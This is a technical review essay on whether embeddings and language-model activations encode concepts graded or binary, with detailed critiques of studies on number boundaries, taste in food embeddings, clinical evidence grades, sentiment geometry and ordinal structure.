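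The advantage at 10 is small because the continuous hypothesis already did well, with a ρ of up to 0.92 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In a regression on the distances, whether a pair crosses the boundary explained a further 5% to 27% of the variance on average, depending on the model. The distance from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between other neighbouring numbers, while the equivalent ratio at 15 was close to 1. These results fit a gradient with a jump between 9 and 10 better than a purely binary encoding, which would not put the numbers on each side in order.

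The effect at 100 is harder to compare with the one at 10. With natural logarithms, the continuous distances between the numbers from 70 to 130 in the second test are at most 0.62, so adding 1 for crossing the boundary makes every pair that crosses it farther apart than every pair that doesn't. Between 4 and 20, continuous distances reach 1.61, so adding 1 affects the order less. This may account for part of the larger advantage at 100.

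Cacioli attributes the jump to the written form of the numbers, not their meaning. Most of the models split a number into one token per digit, so 10 has one more token than 9. Llama treats both as single tokens but still has a jump, so the jump doesn't require a change in the number of tokens. The temperature test supports Cacioli's explanation. It used values from −20°C to 100°C and found no jump at about 22°C, where "cold" becomes "hot" but the written form doesn't change. Cacioli acknowledges that the boundary between "hot" and "cold" is fuzzy, and that a sharper category might give a different result. The range also includes minus signs and changes in the number of digits, which could have obscured a small jump at 22°C.

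Another control used 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". When the prompt gave the words an order, the models' activations reflected that order, but the additive advantage was at most 0.017. Without an order, the advantage was close to zero or negative. Ordering a set of items therefore doesn't automatically produce a large jump.

The models' answers only partly matched their activations. When asked whether numbers had one digit or two, Gemma switched its answer at 10 and Qwen at 11 or 12, but the others had no clear switch. Choosing the larger of two numbers was too easy for four models, which were right at least 99.9% of the time, while the other two performed at chance. Cacioli therefore measured confidence instead. Five of the six models were more confident about pairs that crossed the boundary than about equally distant pairs that didn't (d between 0.23 and 0.55). By the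 standard usually applied to people, this is incomplete evidence of categorical perception, though Cacioli argues that the distances are enough.

Finally, Cacioli tested whether the boundary affects the output of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Cacioli used a probe to find a direction that separated numbers below 10 from the rest, then added it to the activations while the model compared two numbers. At layer 5, this raised the model's confidence by 0.621, about 70 times the effect of random directions. At layer 8 it lowered confidence by 0.242, and at layer 16, where the jump is clearer, the effect was only 0.018. A strong pattern in a layer's activations therefore doesn't mean that changing them will have a strong effect. The probe's perfect accuracy isn't further evidence of a boundary, because it only had to separate 17 points in thousands of dimensions.

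### A decision table

The predictions below assume accurate levels, held-out items and enough items at each level. "Separate clusters" means equally spaced clusters. The predictions omit the shape of the overall distribution because either a graded or a binary encoding can produce one hump or two. None of these tests can distinguish degree from confidence.

| Encoding | ρ within the two groups, on the yes/no axis | Middle levels, on an axis between the extremes | Best model of held-out projections | Displacements between neighbouring levels |
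|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear gradient | Positive in both at every cut-off | Evenly spaced | Line | All agree |
| Graded, unequal steps | Positive in both, but weak where steps are small | In order, unevenly spaced | Averages that can only rise | All agree |
| Binary | Zero in both, but only at the true boundary | Each at one end or the other | Step | Only the one across the boundary is repeatable |
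| Threshold, then a rise | Zero among "no" items, positive among "yes" items | Some at the low end, the rest in order | Averages that can only rise | Repeatable only from the threshold upwards |
| Gradient with a jump | Positive in both | In order, with one large gap | Line plus a step | Agree, except perhaps at the jump |
| Separate clusters | Zero in both at every cut-off | All halfway | One average per level | Repeatable, but 120° apart |
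| No detectable signal | Zero in both at every cut-off | No stable positions | One average for all items | None are repeatable |

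## A worked case: taste and texture in food ingredient embeddings

*Epicure*, a study by Jakub Radzikowski and Josef Chen of the restaurant-technology company Kaikaku.AI, applied both ordinal projection and binary centroid separation to food embeddings. Sour and bitter failed the ordinal test but passed the binary one. They concluded that the embeddings encode these tastes "as binary rather than graded signals". The scores only weakly support that conclusion, because a binary encoding should normally have passed both tests.

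### From recipes to 1,032 ingredients

The embeddings come from FlavorGraph, a 2021 model that gives each ingredient a vector of 300 numbers. Its developers used more than a million recipes to build a network that links ingredients used together, and also linked 416 of the ingredients to flavour molecules. They took walks through this network and trained the vectors so that items close together on a walk got similar vectors. An ingredient's vector therefore reflects the recipes it appears in and, directly or through its neighbours, some chemistry.

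FlavorGraph's list of 6,653 ingredients needed a lot of cleaning because it included aluminium foil, bird seed and many branded products. Radzikowski and Chen had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash simplify and merge the names in three passes, which left about 1,400. After a person reviewed the results, 1,032 remained.

A newer language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, supplied the labels. It rated each ingredient's sweetness, saltiness, sourness, bitterness and umami (savouriness) as none, low, moderate, high or very high (levels 0 to 4). It also rated six textures and estimated chilli heat in Scoville units. In a separate pass, it answered yes/no questions about sour, bitter and five of the textures, such as whether an ingredient is "notably sour or acidic".

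### The scores

The ordinal test used the lowest and highest levels as anchors, except for chilli heat and climate, where it used the lowest and highest thirds. The held-out scores are averages from ten-fold cross-validation, repeated with 20 random splits.

| Dimension | Ingredients | In-sample ρ | Held-out ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoville heat | 57 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Climate, tropical to subarctic | 509 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
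| Umami | 1,032 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Viscosity | 285 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Salty | 1,032 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Sweet | 1,032 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Degree of processing | 1,032 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Bitter | 1,032 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Sour | 1,032 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

The next table gives the results of the binary test, with the ordinal ρ for the same dimension where the study reports one.

| Dimension | In-sample d | Held-out d | Ordinal ρ |
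|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Moisture | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Fattiness | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Crunchiness | 0.93 | 0.66 | – |
| Bitter | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Sour | 0.84 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| Chewiness | 0.79 | 0.60 | – |

The scores for umami, salty and sweet barely change on held-out ingredients, so the embeddings clearly contain information about those tastes. The evidence for Scoville heat is weaker because its axis depends on only about 19 ingredients at each end. With so few, even random heat values would give an in-sample ρ of more than 0.5 if the embeddings have a few dozen effective dimensions. The held-out score is also unreliable. Each fold contained about six ingredients, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.43, about what we would expect if the axis were unrelated to heat. Radzikowski and Chen acknowledge the problem and suggest that the true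 value lies between 0.20 and 0.76.

They also say the cleaning improved most of the scores. For sour, the in-sample d rose from 0.62 on the raw list to 0.84 on the cleaned one. But in-sample scores are more inflated in smaller datasets, and the cleaned list is less than a sixth as long. The held-out d on the cleaned list is 0.58, which is lower than the in-sample d on the raw list, so sour may not have improved at all. The gains for hardness, moisture and fattiness are more convincing, because their held-out scores on the cleaned list are well above their in-sample scores on the raw list (0.59, 0.63 and 0.48).

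The study gives two different sets of ordinal scores for the raw list. One table has a ρ of 0.08 for sour and 0.09 for bitter, and another has 0.00 and 0.04. The difference matters because the first pair, which the study dismisses as noise, would be more than five standard errors above zero with thousands of independent entries. The raw list has many near-duplicates, so its entries aren't independent, but a weak positive relationship is still possible.

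### Checks against laboratory measurements

Gemini's labels could agree with the embeddings only because both reflect the same recipe websites. Radzikowski and Chen therefore compared some of the axes with measurements from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and FooDB, a database of food compounds. They still used Gemini's labels to define the axes, but computed ρ with laboratory values instead of the labels.

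| Axis | Measurement | Ingredients | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | Total sugars (USDA) | 416 | 0.41 |
| Sweet | Total sugars (FooDB) | 430 | 0.40 |
| Moisture | Water (USDA) | 712 | 0.40 |
| Salty | Sodium (USDA) | 684 | 0.29 |
| Umami | Glutamic acid (FooDB) | 494 | 0.24 |

These axes are in-sample, but they were defined without using the measurements. The sweet result is the most reassuring because two databases gave nearly the same correlation, and both matched the one from Gemini's labels. The correlation for umami fell by half, from 0.50 to 0.24. This could be because glutamic acid isn't the only source of umami, but it could also mean that the embeddings match Gemini's umami labels better than the taste itself.

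A second set of checks used no labels from a language model at all. Radzikowski and Chen built axes from the third of ingredients with the least of a nutrient to the third with the most, and scored them on held-out ingredients. The correlations were 0.42 for carbohydrates, 0.40 for protein and for calories, 0.37 for fibre and 0.34 for fat. (A language model helped to match ingredient names to database entries, but not to produce the values.)

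Radzikowski and Chen also tried to find out where the information came from. Of the 1,032 ingredients, 308 trace back to entries that FlavorGraph linked directly to flavour molecules. For glutamic acid, which is one of those molecules, ρ was 0.31 among the linked ingredients and 0.19 among the others. For protein, ρ was almost the same in both groups, at 0.47 and 0.48. FlavorGraph's molecules include none of the common sugars, so Radzikowski and Chen conclude that the information about sweetness comes entirely from recipes, since sweet ingredients appear together in desserts and drinks. Recipes probably explain most of it, but "entirely" is too strong, because fruit aromas could also help to identify sweet foods without any sugar in the network.

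The study has no equivalent check for sour or bitter, so the evidence for both tastes comes only from Gemini's labels. Measured acidity would be the obvious check for sour.

### What a step would predict

A ρ near zero is evidence against a step as well as a linear gradient, since a step normally produces a positive correlation too. This weakens Radzikowski and Chen's argument that a ρ near zero rules out a linear gradient and that a significant d therefore means the encoding is binary.

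For a step that separates the two groups perfectly, the expected ρ was 3p(1 − p) / ρ_max, where p is the share of items above the step. When the groups overlap, the formula needs one more factor:

ρ = 3p(1 − p)(2 × AUC − 1) / ρ_max

The held-out d of 0.58 for sour gives an AUC of about 0.66. The other quantities depend on how many ingredients are at each level. The study does not report these counts for sour or bitter, so the shares below are assumptions.

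Suppose levels 0 to 4 contain 50%, 20%, 10%, 15% and 5% of the ingredients, and the "yes" ingredients are exactly those in the top two levels. Then p is 0.20, ρ_max is 0.93, and a binary encoding should produce a ρ of 0.16. With 1,032 ingredients, the standard error of ρ is about 0.03, so the expected value is about five standard errors above zero. The study found a ρ of −0.02 in-sample and −0.04 on held-out ingredients.

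Other assumptions give different answers. The second set of shares in this table comes from the earlier invented example of 1,000 foods.

| Assumed shares at levels 0 to 4 | Levels above the step | Expected ρ | Standard errors above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 20%, 10%, 15%, 5% | 3 and 4 | 0.16 | 5.3 |
| 50%, 20%, 10%, 15%, 5% | 2, 3 and 4 | 0.22 | 6.9 |
| 70%, 17%, 10%, 2.5%, 0.5% | 2, 3 and 4 | 0.13 | 4.3 |
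| 70%, 17%, 10%, 2.5%, 0.5% | 3 and 4 | 0.03 | 1.1 |

Only the last row is compatible with the reported scores. It requires about 3% of the ingredients, or roughly 30, to be above the step.

The d of 0.58 comes from the yes/no axis, while ρ comes from an axis that is less accurate because fewer ingredients define it, so the expected ρ needs a modest correction. If 20% of the ingredients are sour, the gap between the in-sample and held-out d implies about 36 effective dimensions. An axis from the 516 ingredients at level 0 to the 52 at level 4 would then separate the sour ingredients from the rest with a d of about 0.44. The expected ρ would be 0.13, which is still four standard errors above zero.

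The textures show that the method can produce the expected result. With the shares in the first row, the held-out d values for hardness and fattiness both predict a ρ of 0.23, and the study reports 0.23 and 0.22. The match is partly luck, since the real shares are unknown and Gemini rated hardness on six levels, not five. But hardness and fattiness have the positive ρ that a step or a gradient would produce, while sour and bitter don't.

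### Possible explanations for sour and bitter

The simplest explanation is that very few ingredients are at the top level. In the study, Gemini rated lemon and vinegar "high" for sourness and coffee and dark chocolate "high" for bitterness. The ordinal axis ends at "very high", so none of these examples would have helped define it. If only five ingredients were sourer than lemon, the same estimate of 36 dimensions implies that the axis would typically point about 75° away from the true direction. Even if 20% of the ingredients were above the step, the expected ρ would then be only 0.05, and the measured ρ could easily fall on either side of zero.

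Everyday descriptions of food also suggest that strong sourness and bitterness are uncommon. In *FoodSense* (2026), participants used a word or two to describe the taste of foods in 2,915 images. The ten most common words included "sweet", "salty", "spicy" and "fishy", but not "sour" or "bitter". Images of food are only a rough guide to a list of ingredients, though. The direct check is to count the ingredients at each level, merge "high" with "very high", and run the ordinal test again. The ratings themselves are also worth confirming, because the study describes them inconsistently. In the text, miso, soy sauce and parmesan have "very high" umami, but in a table of examples all three are "high".

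The middle levels could also be out of order. Mildly sour ingredients might appear in one kind of dish and very sour ingredients in another, so that an axis from one extreme to the other puts the mild ones in the wrong place. A researcher can check this by averaging the held-out projections at each level. If the very sour ingredients project well above the ones that aren't sour, but the levels between them are out of order, the embeddings contain information about sourness that the ordinal axis doesn't capture. If the two extremes don't differ on held-out ingredients, the problem is the axis itself.

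A third possibility is that the two sets of labels disagree. The prompt for the levels specified "the inherent taste of the ingredient itself", while the yes/no prompt was about ingredients as people typically use them in cooking. Typical use is closer to what recipes record, which could explain why the yes/no labels fit the embeddings better. In the study's table of examples, the "bitter" ingredients include cumin and vanilla as well as coffee and dark chocolate, and it's unclear whether vanilla would have rated high for bitterness under the first prompt. Some texture labels for the same examples also differ. Gemini rated lemongrass, butter, parmesan and almonds "slightly moist", but answered that only lemongrass was moist.

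The two sets of labels would have to disagree severely to account for the whole pattern. If the encoding is a step that follows the yes/no labels, ρ falls in proportion as the association between the two sets weakens. Lowering ρ from 0.16 to 0.04, about the highest value consistent with the reported −0.02, would require losing three-quarters of that association, which seems unlikely when one model produced both sets. A cross-tabulation would show how far the labels differ, and repeating the binary test with yes/no labels derived from the levels would remove the problem.

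Radzikowski and Chen suggest a fourth explanation, interference from other tastes. The umami and salty axes have a cosine similarity of 0.60, and they say this coupling "suppresses the sour signal". The sour axis does point partly away from both, with similarities of −0.33 to salty and −0.30 to umami. However, those figures are for the yes/no axis, which still separated sour ingredients from the rest. The explanation therefore needs a reason why the coupling would obscure sourness on one axis but not the other, in the same embeddings. It also leaves out bitter, which had the same problem.

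Overlap between tastes is still worth testing. The study tested it for other tastes by removing whatever the remaining four axes could predict. The correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.28 for sweet and from 0.50 to 0.15 for umami, so most of the apparent umami gradient was shared with other tastes, mainly salty. The same calculation might raise the correlations for the levels of sour and bitter. A researcher could also compute ρ separately within fruit, dairy and condiments, where the ingredients differ less in other ways.

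Too few ingredients at the top level seems the most likely of the four explanations, because it applies equally to sour and bitter and fits the study's remarks about lemon and coffee. If it is correct, the ordinal test had little chance of detecting either a gradient or a step, so the near-zero ρ is no reason to prefer one to the other. The binary test doesn't favour a step either, because a gradient cut in two would produce the same d of 0.58.

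### Moisture and the two lists

The study groups its dimensions into seven with ordinal gradients and seven with binary separation. For the textures in the second group, this classification mostly reflects which labels the researchers collected, so it doesn't establish that the embeddings encode those textures as binary.

Moisture, the clearest example, is on the binary list, yet its ordinal ρ of 0.38 falls between those of degree of processing (0.37) and sweet (0.39), which are both on the ordinal list. Its axis also correlates with measured water content at 0.40. Radzikowski and Chen write that the embeddings encode moisture as strongly as several tastes. Viscosity stayed on the ordinal list because of its "robust gradient", but its ρ of 0.43 is not much higher than moisture's, and its held-out value is 0.35.

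Either a single step or a gradient could account for the whole moisture correlation. Moisture's held-out d is 1.00. If half of the ingredients are above a single step, that d predicts a ρ of about 0.40 with Gemini's levels and 0.39 with measured water content, close to the reported 0.38 and 0.40. The same uncertainty applies to sweet, salty and umami, for which the study reports only ρ. A researcher could settle it for moisture by testing whether the wetter ingredients project further among only those that Gemini labelled "moist".

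The abstract lists "the five basic tastes" among the dimensions with significant ordinal gradients, which contradicts the study's results for sour and bitter.

### Caveats in the study

Radzikowski and Chen describe Gemini's labels as proxies, not measurements of taste, and recommend testing with panels of human tasters. They warn that the labels and the embeddings may share information from the same websites. They also point out that yes/no labels "collapse intensity variation" among the "yes" ingredients. This caveat undermines the binary conclusion more than they acknowledge, because a test for graded encoding needs that variation.

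They also say that ordinal projection assumes a linear relationship, and that sour and bitter violate this assumption because their "encoding is non-linear". This could mean that projection does not rise in a straight line with the level of sourness, which is true of any step function. It could also mean that no single direction in the embedding space captures sourness, as when the days of the week are arranged in a circle. The binary test does not support the second reading, because it found separation along a straight line between two centroids. Under the first reading, the encoding could still be linear in the sense of the linear representation hypothesis, with a direction for whether something is sour.

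Other limitations affect the scores more generally. Averaging the vectors of merged entries loses information, and the recipes came mostly from English-language websites. Radzikowski and Chen conclude that their scores are a lower bound on what embeddings of this kind can encode. The in-sample scores are too high to be a lower bound for these embeddings, but the conclusion may hold for better embeddings trained on cleaner data.

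### The retrained embeddings

In May 2026, Radzikowski and Chen released follow-up embeddings trained on 4.14 million recipes in several languages and covering 1,790 ingredients. The embeddings come in three versions, according to The Decoder's *Ask AI what goes with chicken*. Cooc learns from the ingredients that appear together in recipes, Chem from the flavour molecules that ingredients share, and Core from both. Cooc pairs chicken with garlic and onion, while Chem pairs it with beef and pork.

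The follow-up tested ordinal axes for the five basic tastes, which weren't among the flavour categories used in training. The average held-out ρ was 0.32 for Cooc, 0.42 for Core and 0.47 for Chem. The equivalent average in the first study was 0.24, because ρ was close to zero for sour and bitter. If both were still at zero in Chem, the other three tastes would need to average 0.78, far above any held-out score in the first study. So at least one of the two probably has a positive ρ in the new embeddings.

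This makes it less likely that embeddings of this kind can't rank foods by sourness or bitterness. It doesn't explain the original result, because the recipes, the ingredient list and the labels all changed. The taste scores now came from Anthropic's Claude instead of Gemini. Better labels, or more ingredients at the top of the scale, could have raised the correlations without any change in how the embeddings encode taste. A positive average ρ also doesn't show that sour and bitter are graded.

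The follow-up may contribute most to the question by making its embeddings public. Kaikaku kept the cleaned embeddings from the first study private, so outsiders can't easily repeat its tests. Kaikaku's *epicure-core*, the download page for the mixed version, offers the new model under a licence that allows reuse, and The Decoder notes that releasing the models and datasets makes independent verification possible. With the new vectors and a fresh set of sourness ratings, a researcher could count the ingredients at each sourness level, plot their average projection, and test for order among the sour ingredients alone.

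## What tests on language models have found

Language models allow more thorough tests than a fixed list of ingredients does, but most published studies report only a correlation or a classification score, which a binary encoding could also produce.

### Scores that follow the wording

Medical guidelines grade the evidence behind a claim. A treatment backed by several large randomised trials gets a high grade, and one backed by a single small study gets a low one. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether 22 open language models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters encode these grades. The data were 20,611 claims graded very low, low, moderate or high. For each claim, a logistic probe used the activations at the last token to assign a probability to each grade. The claim's score was the average of the grades,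 numbered from 1 to 4 and weighted by these probabilities.

On held-out claims, the median Spearman's ρ between the score and the grade was 0.37 across the models. The AUC for telling one grade from the rest, averaged over the four grades, had a median of 0.72.

The activations seem to distinguish more than two groups of grades. A second probe separated the two lower grades from the two upper ones with a median AUC of 0.69. If the activations encoded only that boundary, the formula from the food example would give a ρ of about 0.25. A single boundary between "very low" and "low" could produce the ρ of 0.37, but only with an AUC of about 0.81. This doesn't show that the groups lie in order along one direction, because the first probe has separate weights for each grade.

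The labels are a bigger problem. About 96% of the graded claims come from one database of trial reports, where a claim's grade is only its trial's rank on a risk-of-bias score. None of those claims has the top grade, "high". The 77 "high" claims in the test set all come from other sources, so a probe could recognise them by their style. If it did so perfectly, the other three grades would need an average AUC of only 0.62 to reach the reported figure. Within a single source, the median AUC was 0.60. The probes named the exact grade 47% of the time, while always answering "low" would have been right 49% of the time.

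Tayebi Arasteh ran several controls, and most of them suggest that the wording of the claims explains the results. A classifier that used only words and letter sequences had an AUC of 0.79, higher than that of any model's activations, and adding the activations made it worse. The correlation that remained after removing what the wording could predict was 0.11 and was not significant in any model. A probe trained on two grading systems and tested on a third was at chance, with an AUC of 0.52.

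The smallest model scored best, and scores fell from 0.76 for the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 0.70 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Larger models may encode evidence just as well but score lower because their longer activation vectors give a probe with a fixed penalty more room to overfit.

Wording may also explain a result about grammar. English speakers can say "She gave the boy the book" or "She gave the book to the boy", and their preference depends on the verb and the nouns. In *Meaning-infused grammar*, Rakshit and Goldberg (2025) used 5,000 such pairs that people had rated for preference on a slider. They sorted the sentences into five tiers, from the strongest preference for either form to none. They averaged each sentence's activations in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and measured how far apart the two forms were in each tier.

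Energy distance compares the distances between the two groups with the distances within each group. Jensen-Shannon divergence divides the space into 1,000 regions and compares the share of each group that falls in each region. On both measures, the forms were furthest apart in the top tier at nearly every layer, and the gap shrank with each lower tier. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

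The relationship is orderly over five levels, but it concerns the distance between two groups, not a sentence's position on an axis. The sentences also differ in more than strength of preference. In the top tier, each form appears with the words that suit it, so "Maria asked him some questions" is on one side and sentences with verbs such as "donate" are on the other. In the bottom tier, both forms suit much the same words. The distance between the groups would therefore shrink from the top tier to the bottom even if the model encoded only the words and the form.

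Rakshit and Goldberg treat typical words as part of what defines a construction, so this is a stronger objection to a graded reading of the activations than to their theory. A stricter test would put both versions of the same sentences in each tier. It would also project every sentence onto an axis from one form to the other and compare its position on that axis with its slider rating.

### Judgments of what is possible

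In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied sentences describing four kinds of events: probable (chilling a drink using ice), improbable (using snow), impossible (using fire) and inconceivable (using yesterday). They computed a direction for each pair of categories by averaging the differences between a model's vectors for matched sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions classified sentences from three other datasets at least as well as the probability the model gave the whole sentence.

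The researchers next compared the directions with people's judgments. They projected each sentence onto the three directions between neighbouring categories, then used logistic regression to predict the share of people who chose each answer. Each prediction came from a regression fitted without that sentence. The examples below, which they chose as illustrations, come from Google's Gemma-2-9B and a dataset not used to define the directions.

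| "Someone is about to…" | People who answered "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The last three rows differ by a single word, and the predictions are in the same order as people's answers. Across the datasets, the directions were also better than the other methods at predicting which sentences people would disagree about. The sentences people disagreed about tended to lie between the clusters, which a strictly binary encoding would not produce.

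However, the share of people who answer "possible" measures how many people think something is possible, not how possible it is. For example, 53% said a person could stay awake for five days, and an American teenager showed that this is possible by staying awake for 11 days in the 1960s. The projection could therefore reflect graded confidence about a yes-or-no fact.

The likelihood of an event comes in degrees, and projections onto the probable–improbable direction correlated strongly with people's ratings of likelihood. This correlation is weaker evidence of graded encoding than it seems, because Lepori and colleagues had used the same sentences to compute the direction, and the ratings covered all four categories. Differences between categories could therefore account for much of the correlation. The decisive test would be whether the correlation holds among probable sentences alone, on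 new data.

The four categories may not lie on one line either. Predicting people's choices among the four categories required all three directions, though fewer were enough for yes/no judgments. If the categories lay on one line in a single space, one direction should have been enough. But the researchers chose the best layer separately for each pair of categories, so the three directions may differ partly because they come from different layers.

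### Preferences between tasks

The highest correlations come from a concept that researchers measured in the models' own behaviour. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one the model completed. From these choices they calculated a utility μ for each of 6,000 tasks. An earlier report from the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula:

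P(the model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

A difference of 1 therefore means that the model picks the preferred task about 84% of the time.

The researchers fitted a ridge regression that predicts a task's utility from the activations at the end of its prompt. For new tasks, the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured utility was 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When they held out a whole topic at a time, such as mathematics or fiction, the correlation fell to 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen.

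A single step does not easily explain these values. Even without noise, a step's correlation with the utilities is at most 0.80 if they follow a normal distribution and 0.87 if they are spread evenly. Qwen's 0.94 exceeds both limits. A step could correlate more strongly only if the utilities clustered into two groups, such as harmful requests and everything else.

One of the study's checks makes that unlikely for Gemma. The researchers refitted the utilities and the probe five times, leaving out one source of tasks each time. Without the main collection of harmful requests, about 10% of the training tasks, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, so it doesn't depend much on those requests. A correlation among harmless tasks alone would be a more direct test.

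A probe could also predict preferences by recognising the type of task. To test this, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to a separate text-embedding model, which represents what a task is about but not what Gemma or Qwen prefers. This probe did worse than the probes fitted to Gemma's and Qwen's activations, and the gap widened on new topics. In a stronger test, the researchers changed the model's preferences with prompts such as "you adore cheese". The change in the probe's score for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices.

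The probe's scores also changed with Gemma's persona. Under the default persona, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless versions of the same tasks. When the prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, they scored 1.15 higher. The text-embedding probe still ranked the harmful tasks lower with the evil persona. A probe fitted to the default persona predicted the evil persona's utilities only weakly, with a correlation of 0.24. The factuality direction that reversed during a conversation behaved similarly. "Preferred" here therefore means preferred by the character the model is currently playing.

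Under the utility measure, a strong preference is a consistent one, so the data can't separate how strong a preference is from how reliable it is. Gilg and colleagues found several probes at right angles to one another that all tracked preferences on familiar kinds of task, so the direction isn't unique.

### The bend in sentiment

The clearest test of how embeddings represent the middle of a scale uses sentiment. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) used 19,257 sentences that people had rated from negative to positive, from texts including Facebook posts, news, Hemingway's prose and Danish hymns. They embedded the sentences with a multilingual model of 278 million parameters. They then drew an axis between the average embedding of sentences rated at least one standard deviation below the mean and the average embedding of those rated at least one standard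 deviation above it. The neutral sentences in between did not affect the axis.

In five-fold cross-validation, the correlation (ρ) between projection and rating was 0.66 to 0.71 in the three collections. An axis from one collection also predicted ratings in the others, with a ρ of 0.64 to 0.67. This transfer is much better than researchers found for clinical evidence or language proficiency, and makes it less likely that the style of one source explains the correlation.

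The method also gave positive correlations for arousal (the intensity of an emotion) and dominance (the sense of being in control). For arousal, ρ was 0.65 on Facebook posts but 0.36 on the mixed collection, where the raters agreed much less, so noisy labels may explain part of the difference.

For labels with few ties, a step can produce a ρ of up to 0.75, so the correlations alone can't establish a gradient for sentiment. The position of the neutral sentences adds more. Lyngbaek and colleagues measured it as follows:

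1. Subtract the negative centroid from the neutral one to get a displacement.
2. Project the displacement onto the negative–positive axis. The result, k, is how far along the axis the neutral sentences lie.
3. Subtract k times the axis from the displacement. What remains points away from the axis at a right angle.

The neutral centroid fell between the two extremes but off to one side, so the three centroids formed a triangle. If sentiment lay on a straight line, nothing would have remained after the third step. In a scatterplot of the literary texts, the sentences followed a curve that the researchers describe as banana-shaped.

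Three centroids in a space with hundreds of dimensions will almost always form a triangle, so the triangle's shape matters more than its existence. If the three groups were equally spaced clusters in no order, the cosine similarity between the step from negative to neutral and the step from neutral to positive would be −0.5. The study found strong positive similarities in every collection, so the two steps point in broadly the same direction, as they should on a graded scale with a slight bend.

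The bend is also evidence against one version of the binary explanation, in which the embeddings encode only "negative" and "positive" and the neutral group is a mixture of the two. If that were true, the neutral centroid would fall on the straight line between the negative and positive centroids. Neutral sentences must therefore have something else in common. It could be a lack of emotion, their subject matter or their length, and the study doesn't determine which.

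These results come from one embedding model and one middle level. They support an ordering of three levels, but they do not show whether very positive sentences project further than mildly positive ones. The researchers could test that by computing ρ separately among the positive and the negative sentences, using the ratings they already have.

### Scales in code, tables and numbers

Researchers can test how many directions are needed to represent the centroids of a scale with many levels. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) does this for four ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They are the indentation of Python code, the row and column of a cell in a table, the order of magnitude of numbers in web text, and the nesting depth of brackets, where each opening bracket adds a level.

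The researchers averaged the activations at each level to get a centroid, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the centroids vary most, followed by the direction with the next most variation, and so on. They also fitted linear probes. The ranges cover the three models.

| Quantity | Levels | Probe score on test items | Components for 90% of the variance between centroids |
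|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0 to 10 | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Table column | 0 to 8 | 98–99.6% correct | 1 |
| Indentation | 0 to 5 | 94–95% correct | 2–3, but 1 in some Qwen layers |
| Table row | 0 to 14 | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude | 0 to 8 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that quantities a model can read from the token itself, such as bracket depth, form a clean one-dimensional curve. Quantities that depend on other parts of the text need more dimensions, and order of magnitude forms no coherent shape.

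But variation along one dimension may not be graded. If ten of the eleven bracket depths had the same centroid and the other had a different one, all the variation between centroids would lie along one line, and the first component would explain 100% of it. The bracket results look a lot like this. In Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 has its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. The probes were also poor at distinguishing depths on new text, though they were at least 99% correct on their training data. The evidence fits a step between "outside all brackets" and "inside some" at least as well as it fits a scale of depth.

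A single outlying centroid could also explain why Qwen's indentation and row centroids suddenly collapse onto one dimension in the middle layers. Several of the strongest features found in Gemma-2-2B responded mainly to level 0, whatever the quantity, so models do seem to represent the start of a structure differently from later levels.

Table columns are a better candidate for a graded encoding. The probes identified almost every column correctly, so the activations distinguish all nine levels. Most of the variation between centroids lies along one line. The remaining check is whether the columns fall in order along that line, with a reasonable gap between each pair.

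Order of magnitude shows the reverse pattern. Its centroids look disorganised, but the probe's R² of 0.69 in Qwen corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83 between its predictions and the true values. Some direction therefore tracks magnitude on new text, although the centroids vary more along other directions. In Cacioli's controlled sentences, by contrast, the distances between small numbers closely followed the differences between their logarithms, with a jump at 10. Web text uses numbers as dates, prices and page numbers, and these different uses may hide the order.

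*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) compared how a pretrained language model encodes digits, size adjectives and the months of the year. It found some order in all three, but each had its own set of directions, so the model has no general axis for "more". Of the three, the months fitted a straight line worst.

### Why days and months form a circle

Days of the week and months of the year repeat in a cycle, so no single direction can put them in order. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent them in circles, and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for sums such as "two days after Saturday".

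The shape appears to come from the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observed that how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. They proved that this symmetry arranges the months in a circle in word embeddings. Historical years, which don't repeat, form a smooth open curve. The circle remained when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the seasons and other shared context, which still link the months indirectly.

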